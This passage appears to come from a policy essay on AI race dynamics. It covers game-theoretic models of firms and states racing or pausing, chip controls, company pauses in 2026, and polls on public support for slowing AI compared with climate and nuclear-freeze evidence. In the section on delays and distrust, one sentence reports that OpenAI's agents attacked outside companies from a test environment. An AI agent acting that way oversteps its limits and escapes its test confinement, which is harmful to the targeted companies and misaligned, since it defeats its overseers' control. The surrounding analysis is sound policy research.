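If a rival copies the leader by relying on its published research or distilling its models, a slowdown by the leader also slows the rival. Even a small effect could be enough to persuade a side to slow down. If the figure fell from 0.8 to 0.7, a side at 20% would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

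In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states take fewer precautions when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because part of each state's safety then depends on the other side. In one version, with an enmity of 0.9, safety is 45% lower when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's than when only the winner's count.

### Seeing what the rival does

In the worked example, each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice, but in a real race governments and companies can speed up or slow down in response to each other. A rival that would race against a passive opponent might slow down if it expected its racing to start a contest it feared.

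*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than AI's maximum speed of 1. Risk begins only when the leading firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by moving no faster than safety research. A firm's profits rise with its own progress at a rate α and fall with its rival's progress at a smaller rate, β.

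The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the risk the firms would run by racing.

| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that a firm gets by racing when its rival races anyway. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes it easier for firms to hold back, because they gain less by outpacing it.

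Firms with a hazard between the cutoffs are like conditional supporters. In one example, a firm that is slightly ahead tries pacing while its rival races regardless. The pacing firm ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make it race.

Both firms in the model agree about the hazard, but the calculation behind the lower cutoff involves only one firm. If the firms start level, a firm that races will do at least as well as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does. If it thinks the hazard is below the cutoff, it would rather race than pace forever. A permanent joint slowdown that nobody enforces will therefore break down if even one side thinks the hazard is that low, however worried the other side is.

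In this model, pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader waits while the other firm races to catch up, and both pace only once they are level. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, this form of cooperation would require the United States to let China catch up. Amodei and Bessent both want to preserve the American lead, so they would be unlikely to accept it.

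#### Delays and distrust

A side can respond to its rival only after it finds out what the rival has done. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that can hide their internal models for a while. The longer a firm can hide a model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so pacing becomes harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden models bring neither profits nor risk until release. This is optimistic about the risk, since OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies from a test environment.

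An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), added distrust. Each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. A country that believes its rival is indifferent to the danger has the same fear. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster, even if each would have stopped had it known that the other would too. With more trust, the firms might either stop together or keep racing. With still more, it becomes worthwhile for one firm to stop first and wait for its rival to follow.

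Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. That is enough for cooperation only because the technology is so dangerous that disaster would strike within about a year of racing, on average, if the example's 10% discount rate is annual. The result changes with the average delay before one firm learns that the other has stopped:

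- With a delay of more than about 28 months, the firms may stop together, though they may also race.
- With a delay of between about 7 and 28 months, they always race. News arrives quickly enough to tempt each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.
- With a delay of less than about 7 months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon find out and follow.

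This result comes from a model in which a firm that stops can never start again. A government that could resume development would risk less by stopping first. The example still suggests that monitoring may need to be fast before it makes a slowdown easier, and that a modest improvement in monitoring could make one harder.

### Leads and chip controls

The worked example starts with two equal sides, but the United States is ahead of China. A lead makes restraint easier only if it is longer than the slowdown. Suppose the leader would stay ahead if both sides raced, and that this outcome is worth 1. If the leader could slow down and still be ahead, slowing would reduce the risk without giving up any of that value, so it should slow down for any *p* above zero. If slowing would let the rival draw level, the leader would give up half the value of winning and should slow only if *p* is above about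 36%. That threshold is higher than the 26.3% for a side that starts level, because the leader has more to lose.

A country can use chip controls to lengthen its lead without its rival's consent. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the two priorities of people who want their country to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) are to slow competitors and to avoid rules that slow their own country down. But a country can also use chip controls to gain time to slow its own development, as Amodei proposes.

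Chip controls may also increase hostility, and Stafford and colleagues found that greater enmity never reduces the risk of disaster and often raises it. A rival that fears permanent inferiority might gamble on a system it doesn't understand. Whether chip controls make a slowdown safer depends on whether the extra time reduces the risk more than the added hostility raises it, and none of these models estimates either effect.

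A leader can also get its rival to hold back by offering something in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The deal needs no outside enforcer because each side gains by keeping it. When the benefit of winning is large, however, it works only if the gap between the two sides falls within a certain range. Sharing technology with China would also conflict with the purpose of the chip controls.

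### What companies did in 2026

The heads of two leading AI companies have expressed conditional support for a pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer a pause, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

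Neither answer suggests that one company races because the other is indifferent. In the worked example, two sides can end up racing even when both put the danger at 20%, if each expects the other to race. Two sides can therefore end up in the same race whether or not they agree about the danger.

The next month Anthropic adopted a safety policy that made pausing depend on whether it had a significant lead. This fits the calculation for a leader, since a company that would stay ahead loses little by slowing down. But the policy therefore requires the least restraint in a close race, where Armstrong and colleagues expect companies to take the fewest precautions.

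Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work later in the year. Google released four models that autumn, but it had probably been preparing them for months, so the releases don't show that it sped up to exploit Anthropic's delay. Even so, Anthropic could not count on its competitors to hold back.

Both companies are American, so a difference in beliefs between countries doesn't explain why they acted differently. Google's managers may have seen less danger in their own systems or expected to lose customers by waiting.

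The company pauses show that a developer can slow down for weeks while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence about a long slowdown to prevent extinction, because a company that pauses to secure its own systems removes most of the risk that they will attack someone and that it will be blamed. In the worked example, if one side's restraint removed all of the risk, that side would slow down even against a racing rival whenever it put the risk above 6.7%. No company can remove the risk of extinction by itself while others are building similar systems, so it has less reason to accept a long delay to prevent it.

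## Whether a rival's indifference weakens support for slowing down at home

No country has slowed its frontier AI development while a rival carried on, so there is no direct evidence of how voters would react. The available evidence comes from hypothetical survey questions and from climate policy, where some countries acted while others did not.

### Pausing and falling behind in six countries

In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked people in six Western countries how likely AI was to destroy humanity. It also asked whether AI was already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because it would bring significant benefits. In every country, more people chose the pause. According to IRTAFAX, support for pausing ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in the United Kingdom, while support for continuing ranged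 from 30.6% to 39.8% across the six countries.

The pause question didn't mention other countries, so someone who would accept a pause only if China joined would give the same answer as someone who would want their country to pause alone.

Another question came closer to separating these groups. Respondents chose between letting their country fall behind others in AI to proceed more safely and responsibly, and refusing to fall behind even if that meant taking risks. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% preferred to fall behind, according to the Greek news site topontiki.gr.

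Press accounts differ on the other countries. The Greek account reports that "relative majorities" in several countries accepted falling behind, meaning that this was the most popular answer but not necessarily chosen by more than half. Digi24 reports a majority in several countries, but it also calls support for the pause a majority, although it was only 45% in Germany, so its figures fit the Greek wording better.

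*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico article saying that Americans were "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said the United States must not fall behind, even at some risk. Figures in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) show that his voters were also less keen on a pause than Kamala Harris's.

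| | Pause | Continue | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 48% | 31% | 22% |
| Harris voters | 58% | 28% | 13% |
| Trump voters | 44% | 40% | 16% |

In the United States, support for a pause exceeded opposition by 17 points when the question left out other countries, but opinion was split when it mentioned falling behind. In the United Kingdom, about as many people accepted falling behind as supported a pause. This may be because Americans, unlike the British, have a lead to lose. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two questions differ in other ways too. Someone might oppose a pause but accept that careful regulation will leave their country a little behind.

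### American polls that name China

When American pollsters ask people to weigh AI safety against speed or competition, respondents usually favor restraint. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup conducted that 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to weigh a careful approach against staying ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a harder question. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China took the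 lead.

| Poll | The cautious answer | The alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China takes the lead | Fewer rules, to protect the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
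| Public First, reported by Goddard | Accept slowing down and potentially falling behind | Don't fall behind, even at some risk | Split |

Mentioning China did not reduce support for caution in the Fox News poll. But the question did not present losing the US lead as a consequence of caution, so respondents could choose the careful approach and assume the country would stay ahead anyway. Support for caution seems weaker in the poll where choosing it meant accepting that the country would fall behind, although the polls also differ in date, sample and wording.

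Most of these polls are also about rules, and a country can regulate AI without slowing it much. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, distinguished between the two in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) lists losing strategic ground to China among the arguments against early regulation, and the survey's main questions paired the case for rules with a counterargument. Voters still preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, and preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, they chose a temporary ban by 63% to 17%.

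An advocacy group has an interest in such results, but pollsters without that interest have also found large majorities for caution. The survey also shows that the size of a majority for safety rules is a poor guide to support for a slowdown, because most people in that majority would choose standards over a ban if they could.

### Wanting to slow down and stay ahead

Many Americans want both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly, at least 59% must have held both views. Similarly, Change Research found in March 2025 that majorities supported stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI development.

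The conflict is sharper in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September 2026. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China.

Those wishes are compatible if the American lead is longer than the slowdown, if China slows down too, or if the United States holds China back by restricting what it can buy. A 2024 AI Policy Institute poll suggests that the last option is popular. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 63% of voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Half thought the United States should use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build such a system as fast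 as possible to outpace China. The more popular option included restraints on rivals, so the poll doesn't show how many people would accept restraint at home alone.

Without such an option, people have to give something up. In autumn 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans how important several goals were for government policy on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

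Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she couldn't understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". A respondent like her would keep supporting a slowdown even if China didn't slow down. But the ratings don't show how common her view is, because respondents could rate both goals as important without choosing between them.

Americans' views on the importance of leading in AI differ widely by party and age. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents to a June survey said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% said somewhat important and 22% said not too or not at all important. The share who said extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, counting those who lean towards each party. It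 was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. A slowdown that lost the country its lead would therefore upset older and Republican voters most, and a Republican president would have particular reason to worry about losing their support.

International coordination might not win those voters over. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* includes a May 2026 poll in which 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. If Republicans would support slowing down as long as rivals did too, more of them might want coordination. Some may not trust other governments to keep an agreement, and others may want the United States to win the race.

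In Gallup's survey, 61% wanted their country to develop AI with allies, in either a broad coalition or a small group, and 14% wanted it to work alone. This suggests more support for cooperation than the Fox News result does, but Gallup's question was about allies and friendly countries. A person who wants to build AI with Japan and the United Kingdom may still oppose a deal with China.

### Who people think is ahead

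How voters react to a rival may depend on who they think is winning. Someone who believes China is ahead may see a slowdown as giving up the chance to catch up, or may feel the United States has no lead to lose.

Two polls from the same month found very different beliefs among Americans about which country leads in AI. Pew reported that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. In Public First's 15-country survey, just over half of Americans saw their own country as the dominant AI power, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI*, a reposted news article.

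Pew's "equal" and "not sure" answers may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If Pew had made everyone choose a country, about three-quarters of the people who gave those answers would have had to pick the United States to bring its total to just over half. Among those who did pick a country, three-quarters chose China. The wording probably matters too, because a person could think that American companies dominate the market while Chinese developers have better technology.

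In most of the countries Public First polled outside the United States, more people thought China was ahead. The Next Web reports that a "clear majority" in 11 of the 15 countries put China ahead on capability and innovation. The reposted article also says that 11 countries see China as the leader, but it doesn't say that a majority in each held that view. It reports that only 23% of Germans saw the United States as dominant, so many may have seen no clear leader. The 11 countries include Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam named the United States.

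These beliefs conflict with the estimates of American officials and company heads, who put the United States months ahead. If voters share the belief that Pew found, warnings about losing the American lead may not have the effect politicians expect. Some voters may conclude that the country has to speed up, but Pew's results by party give little sign of this. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% against 30%) and less likely to think leading was very important. Party loyalty could explain both differences, so the results don't show how people would react if they learned that China had overtaken the United States.

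Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% of Americans in Gallup's 2025 survey were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. In 1965, nearly half thought the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in space. Most Americans in 2025 supported AI safety rules even though few were confident that their country would lead. This is some evidence that people can keep supporting such rules despite bad news about the race, though nobody told those respondents that the rules had caused the decline.

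### Experiments on AI policy

A pollster could measure how a rival's conduct affects support for slowing down at home by giving two groups different versions of the same question. One group might read that China had agreed to slow down under inspection, and the other that China was continuing at full speed. If people were assigned to the groups at random, a difference in support larger than sampling error would be due to what they read about China. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 points, so a ten-point fall would be easy to detect.

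No published study of AI appears to have done this for a slowdown. Three studies come near the question.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary independently at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

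Of the three features, safety had the largest effect. Across the seven countries, proposals that favoured safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that favoured innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. In China, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

People in five of the countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The American result doesn't settle whether most Americans would support restraint only if other countries joined. If so, we might expect them to favour international rules, but Lundgren and Tallberg didn't tell respondents which countries would sign up, or what rivals would do if the rules applied only at home. Some people may also like a common rule but dislike giving authority to an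 international body.

The proposals covered AI at work, in policing and in war, but not the speed of frontier development. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, where a foreign country's choices are most threatening. People may therefore care more about what other countries do when they could be attacked, and voters might see an AI race the same way.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes another experiment, run in 11 countries in spring 2024, that varied the effect of AI on jobs. Support for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when firms cut jobs without making any extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. The effect appeared among voters on the left and right. Because support for AI rules can change a great deal with the expected results, an experiment about China could also find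 a large effect, and the high support in simple polls might not hold.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 69% of Americans supported an open letter's call for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question described the pause as worldwide. Other American polls that year found lower support, but their questions differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the word "worldwide". YouGov also tested three ways of asking about the pause, but neither that test nor any of these polls shows how many Americans would have supported pausing while China continued.

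Even a well-designed experiment would measure reactions to an imagined event. Voters in a real slowdown would see new Chinese products, hear politicians blame each other and perhaps lose work to foreign competitors. A pollster could get closer to measuring real reactions by interviewing the same people before and after a rival's major release and asking whether those who had supported a pause still did.

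### What climate policy suggests

Researchers have studied the same question for much longer in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions pays most of the cost, while the whole world shares the benefit. In theory, each country would rather free ride, benefiting from others' cuts without making its own, and voters should resent paying when other countries do not.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Tingley and Tomz used surveys from the United States and 25 other countries to test whether people think this way. They found little support for cutting fossil fuel use if and only if other countries do the same. They found significant support for continuing to cut while punishing countries that keep polluting in some other way, such as with trade sanctions or public criticism, especially when those countries were breaking a treaty.

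For AI, this suggests that if China refused to slow down, voters might demand tighter chip controls rather than abandon the slowdown at home. That would fit the popularity of export restrictions among Americans.

Participation by other countries does affect support for climate agreements. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) found that agreements were more popular when they covered more countries, cost less or included a small penalty for missing a target. The two results are compatible, because someone can prefer a treaty with more members and still want to act if few join.

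The climate research closest to the AI claim is about countries that break their promises. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) used survey experiments to study how people would react if other countries failed to meet their commitments under the 2015 Paris Agreement. They concluded that such failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the agreement.

Governments haven't always waited for each other either. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, in 2001, the European Union ratified it in 2002 and opened its carbon market in 2005. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed the evidence for the free-rider account and found it weak compared with the theory's influence. They argue that conflict within countries explains climate policy better. Coal companies and their workers fight policies that would cost them money,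 while groups that would benefit push for those policies.

If AI policy works the same way, a slowdown might collapse because companies and investors would lose money, not because voters resented China. Those companies could still cite China in arguing against the slowdown. It would then be hard to tell from a poll whether voters had abandoned the slowdown because of China's conduct or because a campaign that mentioned China had persuaded them.

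Aklin and Mildenberger also point out that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. A government that refuses to cut emissions may fear free riders or be protecting its coal industry, and it can claim the first when the second is true. The same problem would arise if a government ended an AI slowdown and blamed China.

#### A race has a winner

The main weakness of the climate parallel is that cutting emissions doesn't let a rival dominate the country that cuts them. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany doesn't emit reduces warming by about the same amount whatever China does. A country that slows down in an AI race may lose military and economic power to its rival while removing little of the danger. Voters who tolerate free riders on climate could react quite differently to a rival that might threaten them.

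Climate policy also has local benefits, such as cleaner air, and it unfolds over decades. A slowdown in AI might delay new medicines, and voters could see the country fall behind within months.

The nuclear arms race resembles an AI race more closely in this respect. In May 1982 a New York Times/CBS News poll found that 72% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze if the Soviet Union did not gain from it, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger. This fits the claim about AI, and it happened when public fear of nuclear war was at its height. The poll is a reason for caution about relying on the climate experiments, though voters could see nuclear strength as a direct threat more easily than they can see a lead in AI as one.

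### What people think others believe

Voters can react only to what they think people in other countries believe. A perception gap is the difference between that and what those people actually believe. If Americans greatly underestimated how worried people in China were about AI, some might reject a slowdown because they wrongly thought the Chinese public was indifferent.

People underestimate how willing others are to act on climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Respondents were asked whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would do the same. On average, 69% were willing, but people guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens were. People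 who thought that others would contribute were more willing to contribute themselves.

This result and Tingley and Tomz's finding that few people want climate policy to depend on other countries can both be true. Andre and colleagues asked about personal payments and fellow citizens, while Tingley and Tomz asked about national policy and foreign governments. A person may hesitate to give money if their neighbours don't, yet still want their government to act whatever China does.

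*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2019) studied Americans and Chinese, including political and intellectual elites as well as the general public. All these groups underestimated how many people held pro-climate views and tended to assume that others thought as they did. In an experiment, respondents' support for climate policies rose after they corrected their beliefs about other people's opinions.

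Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI risk. To measure the gap, researchers would need to ask Chinese and American adults how likely AI is to cause human extinction, then ask each group to guess the other's answers. Chinese officials or citizens who heard Trump dismiss the extinction warnings as a hoax might conclude that Americans weren't worried, although most Americans saw at least a moderate risk.

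Americans may underestimate Chinese concern about AI. Politicians and journalists usually compare the two countries by their optimism about AI, but the countries seem to differ much less on whether unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. An American who knew only the optimism figures could easily imagine a larger difference in fear than the surveys support.

Worried Americans may instead overestimate how worried people in China are, if they assume that everyone shares their fear, as people tend to do on climate change. Correcting that belief could reduce support for a slowdown among conditional supporters.

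Mistakes about public opinion would matter most if they led leaders to misjudge what a rival government would accept. In the worked example, that kind of error caused a needless race. A poll that corrected a false belief about the Chinese public might make American voters more open to a deal, but American negotiators would still need to find out what the Chinese leadership believes.
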